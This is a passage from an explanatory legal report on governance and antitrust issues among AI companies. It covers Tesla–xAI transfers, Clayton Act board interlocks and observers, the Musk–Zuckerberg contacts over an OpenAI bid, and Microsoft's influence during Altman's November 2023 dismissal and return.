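No court has ruled on any of this. In April 2024 Tesla proposed moving its legal home to Texas and adopting a bylaw that required derivative suits to be filed there. Stockholders filed the second of the xAI suits on 13 June, hours before the vote that approved the move. On 13 April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced the bylaw and dismissed the suits without considering whether Musk had done anything wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that Judge Bonnie David had taken over the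 cases days earlier. McCormick had reassigned them by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, after Musk's and Tesla's lawyers accused her of bias.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026). If they lose, they can sue in Texas, but Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*, 2026). The allegations may therefore never reach trial, so a director of an affiliated company should not count on a later lawsuit to correct a bad transfer.

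Tesla has since invested in xAI. It told stockholders in January 2026 that it had agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock on terms consistent with those of other investors in the same round. Matching their terms is a useful safeguard because investors with no tie to Musk had reason to resist an inflated price. Tesla's directors still had to decide whether the company should own part of a lab that Tesla stockholders were accusing Musk of taking from it.

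The following month SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs, bought xAI in a deal that reportedly valued the lab at about $250 billion. AllMind's *Tesla director pay lawsuit sees lawyer fees slashed by $100 million* notes speculation that further combinations involving Tesla could follow. Musk led both buyer and seller in the SpaceX deal, whereas his cousin was chief executive of SolarCity when Tesla bought it. The merger also complicates the remedy that the Tesla plaintiffs want, since Musk's xAI shares have presumably become SpaceX shares.

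The related-party section of Tesla's annual proxy statement is the place to start tracing these dealings, because it should list investments and sales between the companies. It might not show a change in the order in which Nvidia delivers its chips, since that may produce no invoice between Tesla and xAI. Purchase orders, delivery schedules and emails with Nvidia are more likely to show such a change.

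### Why Musk is not xAI

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he and xAI both asked for an order against the alleged ban on funding OpenAI's competitors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could not bring that claim personally, writing that "Musk himself is not xAI", because he had shown no harm of his own that antitrust law protects against.

She observed that his argument seemed to imply that he was xAI's alter ego, meaning that courts could treat him and the company as one. His lawyers confirmed that they were not arguing this. An owner who accepted that label could become liable for the company's debts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then considered the request as xAI's alone and refused it.

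The ruling decided only who could claim to have been harmed, and did not concern Tesla. But the principle behind it, that a company is legally separate from the person who runs it, applies to transfers too. If harm to xAI is not harm to Musk, then chips that belong to Tesla are not his to give to xAI, even though he is Tesla's chief executive and founded xAI. The "one brain" cases do not help him much, because they let a director share information with a stockholder of the company whose board he sits on, but do not let him use one company's secrets to build another company's product.

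### Four questions before anything moves

A board can test a proposed transfer between affiliated companies by asking who owns what is being transferred, who approved the transfer, what the price is, and what record supports it.

| | Information | Staff | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Usually the company that produced it, subject to its promises to customers and partners | Nobody owns an employee, but the employer is paying for the working hours | The company that bought them; for undelivered chips, the one whose order comes first |
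| Who approved it? | Directors with no stake in the recipient, unless a contract already allows it | The same directors, if an executive of both companies is recruiting or lending the staff | The same directors, before the supplier changes the delivery |
| At what price? | What an outsider would pay for a licence | Full cost of the hours lent, and something for the disruption | Market rent or resale value, including the value of early delivery |
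| On what record? | A written licence that lists the data and permitted uses | A secondment agreement and timesheets, or a resignation and a new contract | Minutes, a dated agreement and the supplier's revised schedule |

Staff need the most care, because people are generally free to change jobs. An engineer who resigns from a carmaker and joins a lab has done nothing wrong if she leaves the carmaker's confidential files behind. The case is different if the chief executive of both companies recruits her for the lab, or if she works on the lab's models while the carmaker pays her.

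Suppose an executive runs both a robot maker and a lab, and the robot maker has 5,000 chips but no power for its data centre until the spring. He wants the lab to use them in the meantime, which could benefit both companies. The robot maker's independent directors should first find out whether the chips would otherwise stand idle and what an unconnected lab would pay to rent them. They can then approve a lease with a return date and a penalty for missing it, while the executive stays out of their discussion. If the lab needs the chips immediately, the directors can agree by email to a loan of a week or two and settle the rent before it ends.

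## Testing whether a shared director or board observer breaks antitrust law

Independent directors can approve a deal between two affiliated companies, such as a fair rent for a batch of chips. But if the companies compete, antitrust law may forbid one person from helping to run both, and the directors' approval can't override that.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute of 1914, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, which lawyers call an interlock. *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* (Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) describes this as one of the few things antitrust law forbids without giving the accused a chance to justify it. A plaintiff need not show that the shared director leaked anything or that prices rose. The ban exists because a shared director makes it easy for rivals to coordinate their decisions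 and exchange competitively sensitive information, such as non-public prices, plans or model schedules.

### What section 8 requires

The text of the U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024) applies only when someone holds both posts at the same time. A director who leaves one lab on Friday and joins its rival on Monday does not create an interlock, although she must still keep the first lab's secrets.

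The ban applies only to someone who is a director or officer of both companies, and an "officer" is someone the board elects or chooses. That includes a chief executive but not an adviser the chief executive takes on, so the ban misses most informal advisers. Zilis was a director of OpenAI, but her reported work for Musk would probably not have made her an officer of Tesla, so the ban would probably not have covered her even if the two companies had competed.

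The statute applies only if both companies are corporations engaged in commerce, and it excludes banks. Before October 2025 OpenAI did business through partnerships and limited liability companies, which are not corporations in the ordinary sense. *All A-Board?* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, mentions a reading of "corporations" that includes limited liability companies, but a defendant could contest it. OpenAI Group is now a corporation, so it could not raise this defence.

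The companies must also compete with each other enough that an agreement to stop would break antitrust law. A cloud company that hosts a lab's models and also sells its own competes with the lab, even if the two are close partners. Negotiating over price does not make a lab and its chip supplier competitors.

Each company must also have capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly its net worth) above a threshold that changes every year. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set it at $54,402,000 from 16 January 2026. Older documents give lower figures, such as the $48,559,000 Judge Gonzalez Rogers used in March 2025.

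A director who was eligible when elected gets a one-year grace period if a later change in either company's affairs creates an interlock. Suppose she sits on the boards of a lab and a software company, and the software company starts selling a rival chatbot on 1 March 2027. She has until 1 March 2028 to leave one of the boards. During that year, the lab should still keep her away from its plans for competing with the software company. Someone who joined the second board after the launch would get no grace period.

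### When competing sales are too small to count

Section 8 makes exceptions for companies that compete only a little. They depend on "competitive sales", which are a company's gross revenue in its last completed financial year from everything it sells in competition with the other company. The ban does not apply if any one of these is true:

- Either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200, the 2026 figure.
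- Either company's competitive sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competitive sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

In the following invented examples, a lab shares a director with a large partner company that has $250 billion in annual sales.

| Partner's competitive sales | Lab's competitive sales | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion (1.6% of its total) | $10 billion (100%) | No, because the partner is below 2% |
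| $5 billion (2%) | $10 billion (100%) | Yes, because the partner must be below 2%, not at it |
| $7.5 billion (3%) | $300 million (3%) | No, because both are below 4% |
| $7.5 billion (3%) | $3 million (100%) | No, because the lab is below $5,440,200 |

In the first example, the partner could be the lab's most dangerous rival, since $4 billion is a lot of business to the lab. The exception still applies because $4 billion is a small part of the partner's sales, so the 2% rule helps very large companies most.

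The exceptions also depend on last year's revenue, which is a poor measure of competition between AI labs because two labs may be competing to train similar models long before either sells one. Until February 2018, Musk was both chief executive of Tesla and co-chair of OpenAI, but OpenAI had nothing on sale, so section 8 would not have stopped him even if Tesla had been building the same technology. If Zilis had stayed on OpenAI's board in March 2023 and become an officer of xAI, the ban would not have applied until xAI had enough sales, though her duty of loyalty to OpenAI would have been a problem from the start.

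### Observers and representatives

In November 2024, Musk, Zilis and xAI brought a section 8 claim over Reid Hoffman's seats on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and over the observer seat that Microsoft's Dee Templeton held at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid such overlaps and to stop the companies benefiting from any sensitive information they had wrongly obtained through them. OpenAI and Microsoft opposed the request.

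Hoffman held the kind of posts the statute names. Templeton's case was harder because she was an observer without a vote and, as a vice president, may not have been an officer chosen by Microsoft's board.

The government's two antitrust agencies gave the judge their view of the law in the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), dated 10 January. They took no position on the facts. They argued that a company can violate section 8 through someone it sends to a rival's board. This is the theory of deputization, under which a company itself serves as a director when its representative sits on another company's board. The agencies relied mainly on three decisions:

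- In TRW v. FTC (1981), the Ninth Circuit held that section 8 applies to a corporation that chooses a director as well as to the person who serves.
- In Square D v. Schneider (1991), a federal court in New York held that a plaintiff can sue a company that tries to put its own agents, with whom it has employment or business ties, on a competitor's board.
- In Reading v. Oaktree (2003), another judge of that court asked whether one could legitimately say that the investment firm itself was serving as a director.

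TRW matters most in California, where federal trial courts must follow the Ninth Circuit. The theory fits well when an employee takes a board seat at her employer's request and reports back to the employer. It is harder to apply to Zilis, who joined OpenAI's board at Altman's invitation.

The agencies wrote that nobody can "evade liability by serving as an 'observer' on a competitor's board". They then claimed only that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances". Their example was a company that uses an observer to get into a meeting that section 8 would otherwise bar it from attending. They cited no court decision that treated an observer as a director.

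In December 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent, under Justice Department scrutiny, removed two directors from the board of the games company Epic and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there. When the FTC settled a case against the gas producer EQT in 2023, three commissioners warned that an observer can see a rival's secrets and influence its decisions. These settlements are a good guide to what the agencies will demand, but weaker evidence of what a judge would order, since companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

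The agencies' reading had support from both parties. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak supported the filing but disagreed with one part about another statute. Ferguson also welcomed the filing as a defence of Musk after what he called the Commission's "multi-year war" against him.

### The ruling on Hoffman and Templeton

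OpenAI argued that there was nothing left to decide, because neither Hoffman nor Templeton still had a role on its board. The agencies replied that resignation alone does not end a section 8 claim. In United States v. W. T. Grant Co. (1953), the Supreme Court reasoned that a defendant who stops after being sued is "free to return to his old ways". In TRW, the Ninth Circuit let the case continue even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand again and sworn to avoid such posts in future.

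The agencies also pointed out that a rival can keep using secrets after the person who brought them has left. A director who learned a lab's pricing plans in January and resigned in February may already have caused most of the harm.

On 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim because it came too late. She distinguished between a dispute that ends during a lawsuit and one that was already over when the plaintiff sued. In W. T. Grant, a director resigned just after the government filed its complaint. Musk filed his first complaint in August 2024, within a month of Templeton's departure, but it did not mention section 8. He and his co-plaintiffs added the claim in November, four months after she left.

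The judge relied on Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment (1998), in which the Supreme Court required a plaintiff seeking an order about future conduct to show a present or threatened injury from the start. She thought following TRW on this point would conflict with that later decision. The plaintiffs said Hoffman might return, but their evidence was news articles and interviews in which he sounded unhappy about resigning. She found this insufficient, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and dismissed the section 8 claim.

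She therefore never decided whether Microsoft and OpenAI competed, whether an observer can be a director, or whether Microsoft had served through Templeton. Her order also did not separately discuss the agencies' point about secrets that stay with a rival. A future plaintiff might do better by identifying particular information that the rival still has and can use. The government is also in a stronger position than a private plaintiff, since the Justice Department sued in W. T. Grant and the FTC brought the case in TRW.

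The two official documents give different dates for Hoffman's board service. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs complained about his service at OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023, and that he had been on Microsoft's board since 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission summarised the same complaint as saying he was on both boards from March 2017. The complaint may have used the date he joined Microsoft's board as the start of the overlap. Neither document is a finding about his dates, and OpenAI's board minutes would be better evidence. The difference did not affect the ruling, because both versions end in March 2023.

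Even with standing, the plaintiffs would have had to show that the 2% exception didn't apply. Microsoft had sales of about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, so the ban could apply only if at least $4.2 billion or so came from products that competed with OpenAI's. Its sales of AI models and coding assistants were probably well below that. But if ChatGPT also competed with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the plaintiffs could have added search and news advertising, which brought in about $12 billion. The result would have depended on how broadly the court defined the competition.

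The grace period might also have protected Hoffman. If the two companies became competitors only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he left well within a year. Templeton could not have used that argument because she arrived a year after the release.

### When an adviser has no seat

Section 8 does not apply to someone who advises two labs without being a director, officer or observer at either, but section 1 of the Sherman Act might. That section forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not the companies involved share personnel.

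Proving an agreement between the companies is the hard part. It need not be written or openly stated, and a court may infer one if a company invites others to join a plan and they then act as if they had accepted. Some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their effect. For most others, a court examines the effect on competition. In United States v. United States Gypsum Co. (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging price information is not always illegal, and that its legality depends partly on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

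A go-between can be liable for organising such an agreement even if it does not compete with the parties. In United States v. Apple (2015), a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple sold e-books rather than publishing them.

Suppose an informal adviser talks every week to the heads of three labs. She tells each that the other two will raise prices in June if it does, and all three raise them. A court could infer an agreement from the messages and the matching price rises, and could find that the adviser was part of it. If she instead tells one lab only that another's model is late, she may be breaking a promise of confidentiality, but a single leak is weak evidence of an agreement to restrain trade.

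Good intentions do not exempt the labs from antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because it endangered public safety. An adviser who carries safety findings between labs should therefore not discuss prices, customers or launch dates unless competition lawyers have approved the exchange.

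xAI's claim about a ban on funding OpenAI's rivals, which Altman denied imposing, shows how much evidence a section 1 case needs. xAI relied on three news articles, to which Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave "little weight" because they were hearsay, and admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor to confirm its theory. She also found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on such a ban, and held that a close business relationship could not by itself make one company responsible for the other's conduct.

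Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader, because it bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. Only the FTC can enforce it, but private plaintiffs can sue under a similar California law. In its 1977 Kraftco decision, the FTC held that certain interlocks could not escape liability through the "allegedly porous wording of Section 8". In Musk's case, the agencies told the judge that rivals who exchange confidential, competitively significant information might violate Section 5, and that she could consider this under the California law.

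Ferguson would have left this part out. He argued that California courts may borrow from federal decisions on section 5, but that a ruling on California's law could not affect the FTC's own powers. He added that the agencies' section 5 argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". Ferguson now chairs the FTC, as Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports, so a lab's rivals should not count on the Commission using section 5 against an informal adviser.

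### Musk, Zuckerberg and the bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 Musk, who ran xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, discussed buying a third AI company. Meta also develops AI models, but neither man sat on the other's board, so section 8 did not apply.

Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, quotes texts between Musk and Zuckerberg from an unsealed court exhibit. On 3 February Zuckerberg offered to help with DOGE, the federal cost-cutting effort Musk was leading. Musk then asked whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested calling the next day.

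A week later Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent from a group of buyers, offering $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI gave the letter to the court, where Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets to a for-profit business. His side called the letter "entirely irrelevant". The judge remarked that it undermined his claim that such a transfer would cause irreparable harm, though she did not need it to reach her decision.

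According to Reuters (Meenaktshi and Kalia), OpenAI said in a court filing that August that Musk had disclosed under oath that he and Zuckerberg had communicated about possible financing or investment. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. OpenAI also wanted Meta's internal messages, but Meta replied that they were irrelevant and that OpenAI should ask Musk for any documents it needed.

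The filings confirm that Musk approached Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg was willing to talk. The reports do not establish whether the call took place or what either man said. Musk's lawyers wanted to keep his exchanges with Zuckerberg out of the trial, calling them "tangential and prejudicial".

Under section 1, an investigator would look for an agreement between Musk and Zuckerberg. Musk invited Zuckerberg to join the bid, but there is no public evidence that Zuckerberg accepted. Even a joint bid would not automatically have been illegal, since few buyers could raise $97 billion alone. If a joint bid had succeeded, the antitrust agencies would have had good reason to review it as a merger, because two competitors would have been buying a third.

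An agreement between two potential bidders not to compete for the same target would be more worrying. It would therefore matter whether Meta had planned its own offer and dropped it after talking to Musk, though nobody has reported that it did. The men could also have exchanged sensitive information about their own companies, because the price a lab would pay for OpenAI's technology may reveal how far behind the lab thinks it is.

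The FTC has used section 5 against companies that invited a competitor to fix prices, even when the competitor refused. Musk's text proposed a joint purchase, which is a different kind of invitation. The public evidence does not show that the contact broke either law.

OpenAI alleges in a counterclaim that the bid was a "sham" meant to harm the company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August 2025 that Musk must face the counterclaim. It belongs to the postponed second phase of the case, but the bid still came up at the first trial. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document on 30 April, accidentally opening the way for wider evidence about the bid.

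### Enforcement since 2025

The agencies have continued to enforce section 8 under the Trump administration. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced that three directors had resigned from the board of Sevita Health in response to the commission's enforcement of the ban. It urged companies to check for overlaps with competitors whenever they add board members.

An inquiry closer to AI concerns the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August, Fortune (2026) carried the first report that the Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners were improperly serving on the boards of competing AI companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* that the investigation was then nearly a year old and could end without any action. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and another partner, Martin Casado, is a director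 of Fivetran. Both companies sell software for managing and analysing data.

No single person sits on both boards, so the Department would have to show that the firm itself serves through its partners. It would also have to show that the companies compete enough. They overlap in some areas and work together in others, according to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026). Casado was also a director of dbt Labs, which Fivetran bought in June 2026 after the Department reviewed the deal for months and cleared it without conditions.

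Such overlaps are common. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, summarises *Anticompetitive Directors* (2025), a study by Lane Miles, Mark Lemley and Rory Van Loo that used data on more than 75,000 companies. By that account, the study found 1,777 cases of one person serving on the boards of two direct competitors, involving 2,309 companies, and another 4,632 cases in which two people from the same investment firm sat on rival boards. Stanford Law School's *Award-Winning Antitrust Study Finds Competitors Share Directors Far More Often* gives 2,309 as the number of instances, not companies, so the figure is worth checking in the study itself. Some of these overlaps may be legal under exceptions that depend on sales figures, which private companies rarely publish.

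Lemley told Fortune that a shared director will not want to encourage either company to hurt the other, and may even encourage them to merge. Partners at Sequoia Capital sit on the boards of the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, which agreed in November 2026 to a $17 billion merger. Lemley thinks the deal raises "all sorts of antitrust alarm bells", but says no one can tell whether the government will try to block it.

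Investment firms often back several AI companies, so a lab can have this problem without sharing a director with anyone. Before accepting an investor's nominee, a lab should ask which other boards the firm's partners and observers sit on. If the Justice Department takes the Andreessen Horowitz case to court, a judge may have to decide when an investor counts as serving on a board through the people it sends, a question Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not decide in Templeton's case.

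## Judging when an investor's informal influence amounts to control: Microsoft and OpenAI

An investor can heavily influence a lab without appointing anyone to its board. Agreements from 2019 and 2021 entitled Microsoft to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements left out that right. These details come from a footnote in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI.

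UK merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. An investor has de facto control if it can determine that policy in practice, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction.

The CMA sees no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so it looks at how the two companies deal with each other in practice as well as at their contracts. A director or journalist can assess any powerful outsider in a similar way, by asking whether the lab could refuse what the outsider wants and whether it ever has.

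### What Altman shared with Microsoft before the crisis

OpenAI's leaders could reach Nadella directly years before Microsoft invested. In June 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, spoke to him about getting 10,000 servers to train AI to play the video game Dota 2. Nadella took the idea to his cloud executives, who found it far too expensive, and OpenAI went to Google instead. GeekWire found this episode among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. It cautions that the latest batch is a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case.

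In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman sent Microsoft his plans for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and related services. Nadella circulated them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an effort to bring researchers together so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

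Nobody has reported that Scott or Nadella put the question to a donor. Asking Musk would have been easy, since Nadella testified that he and Musk have each other's phone numbers. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Microsoft's lawyer brought this up to make a different point, that Musk had never contacted Nadella to object to the deals announced in 2019, 2020 and 2023.

The 2019 investment also gave Microsoft a veto over some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from that June describes "Major Decisions" that needed approval from partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the 2025 conversion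 to a public benefit corporation. Microsoft could therefore block a restructuring on which a large financing led by SoftBank depended.

The notes of an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives are harder to interpret. According to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, the executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to mean "presumably" OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". GeekWire describes the same notes as a discussion of the perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI. Musk had complained publicly a month earlier that Microsoft had captured the lab, so the executives may have been worried about appearances, but they may also have been describing what they believed. It would be premature to treat the phrase as an admission without reading the full exhibit.

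In February 2022 Altman shared another plan with Microsoft, this time to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". US tax law forbids a charity to operate for the benefit of private parties, and a charity that controls a fast-growing business can risk breaking that rule. The plan may have had sound legal reasons, but it would have taken power from the nonprofit's directors. The order does not say whether they had seen it when Altman sent it to Microsoft.

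Microsoft's money also affected what OpenAI's staff worked on. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, wrote in 2022 that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that revenue before they would justify the next investment. This is second-hand evidence of what the two men wanted, but Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important for keeping Microsoft's investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales effort.

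Altman treated his board and his largest investor differently when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of the release from Twitter. Zilis, also a director then, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern", according to Lopatto and Field (2026). Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

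In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella preferred sooner, and the paid version launched on 1 February. Nadella's answer probably changed little, because Altman already had that date in mind. But Nadella had a chance to comment on the timing, whereas at least two OpenAI directors had no such chance before ChatGPT was released less than two months earlier.

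### November 2023, day by day

On Thursday 16 November, four of the nonprofit's six directors (Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

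The directors did not consult Microsoft. Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes Nadella as testifying that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". The CMA's published decision mentions no right to advance notice, though it blacks out some of Microsoft's contractual rights. At first Nadella publicly accepted the change, saying in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team".

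At 7:42 a.m. on Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman, who was on a call with the board: "Call when done. I have one idea." That evening he forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk". Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion.

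The timing matters because Altman was still negotiating with the directors, who may not have known that he now had somewhere to take his staff if they refused to reinstate him.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Murati began an exchange of 78 texts over 14 hours. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the texts from the trial exhibits. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b". If Altman's text is accurate, Nadella rejected a proposed settlement in a conversation with a director, which is his most direct intervention with the board in the reported record.

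While still in the post the directors had given her, Murati wrote that she hoped "Satya can help undo this". The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. At 11:53 p.m. Pacific time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In the same statement, he said he looked forward to working with Shear.

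Field dates one of Altman's texts to about 2:30 a.m. on Monday. That is probably not Pacific time. If it were, Nadella would already have publicly named Shear as the new chief executive when Altman later asked Murati who it was. Anyone building a timeline from these exhibits has to check the time zones.

**On Monday 20 November**, more than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Google or Musk. Nadella told an interviewer that "surprises are bad", but did not make clear whether Microsoft would seek its own directors, according to *After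 being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023).

**Tuesday 21 November.** At 6:31 a.m. Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Altman spent much of the day texting Microsoft about possible directors. At 10:03 p.m. OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo on it. The changes took effect on 29 November.

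Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, also supported Altman publicly that week and, according to press accounts, advised him privately. Chesky had no post at OpenAI or Microsoft and was not on the text thread about new directors. An investigator would need Altman's call records and any messages between the two men to find out what Chesky contributed.

Nadella's testimony makes it fairly clear that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or xAI. He said of the team, "We wanted to hang on to the band." Hiring them at Microsoft was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought losing them to a competitor would have been the worst outcome. A chief executive is supposed to protect his company's investment in this way, and Nadella owed OpenAI's nonprofit no duty of loyalty.

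### What Microsoft proposed and what the directors decided

Altman held no post at OpenAI when he asked Microsoft's executives about future members of OpenAI's board. He was negotiating his return, and the people they discussed would supervise him if he came back. The court released most of their names when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire published them.

| Candidate | What Microsoft's executives said | Outcome |
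|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, then Nadella pointed to his Amazon ties | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great", and Nadella liked the message | Did not join |
| Larry Summers | Smith called him "mercurial" and "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |
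| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |

GeekWire describes the exchange as "closer to a shadow veto". California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further, telling reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one to "personally vet and approve" the nonprofit's new directors. OpenAI and Microsoft deny Musk's allegations. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI began the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

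Summers's appointment supports Nadella, because Summers joined even though Smith objected to him. But before he joined, Altman asked Microsoft's executives, "can you guys live with it?", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number so he could call him that night. Altman evidently thought he needed Microsoft's consent, or at least wanted it. Nobody knows what Altman would have done if Nadella had refused.

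Nadella said he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. OpenAI also had reason to be wary of someone close to Google. It had less reason to exclude someone with ties to Amazon, which could have become an alternative supplier of computing power, as it did in 2025. At trial, Nadella was asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, and he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

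The directors made several decisions that Microsoft did not want. They dismissed Altman without consulting it, and on Sunday night they appointed Shear instead of taking Altman back. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Altman did not immediately return to the board. But the directors gave way on the main issue, Altman's return as chief executive, after most of the staff had threatened to leave for jobs at Microsoft.

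The reported messages do not show whether the outgoing directors knew that Microsoft had commented on the candidates. Altman could have left a name off his list because Nadella disliked it, and the directors would have seen only the list. A board can't weigh an investor's interest in a proposal if it doesn't know that the investor helped write it.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, the directors who had dismissed Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. The text thread shows that Altman's proposal for the new board had Taylor handling it, so Altman suggested who should oversee the investigation into his own dismissal and discussed the arrangement with OpenAI's largest investor. Taylor may still have been a fair choice,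 and the outgoing directors accepted him.

The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The summary also said that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. Altman returned to the board and three new independent directors joined it, but Brockman did not return to the board.

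Testimony in 2026 made Altman's conduct look worse than the summary had. Toner described a pattern of deceit and resistance to board oversight, and said warnings from Murati and Sutskever had materially added to the directors' concerns. Sutskever had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said her own criticisms were "completely management related". Altman blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

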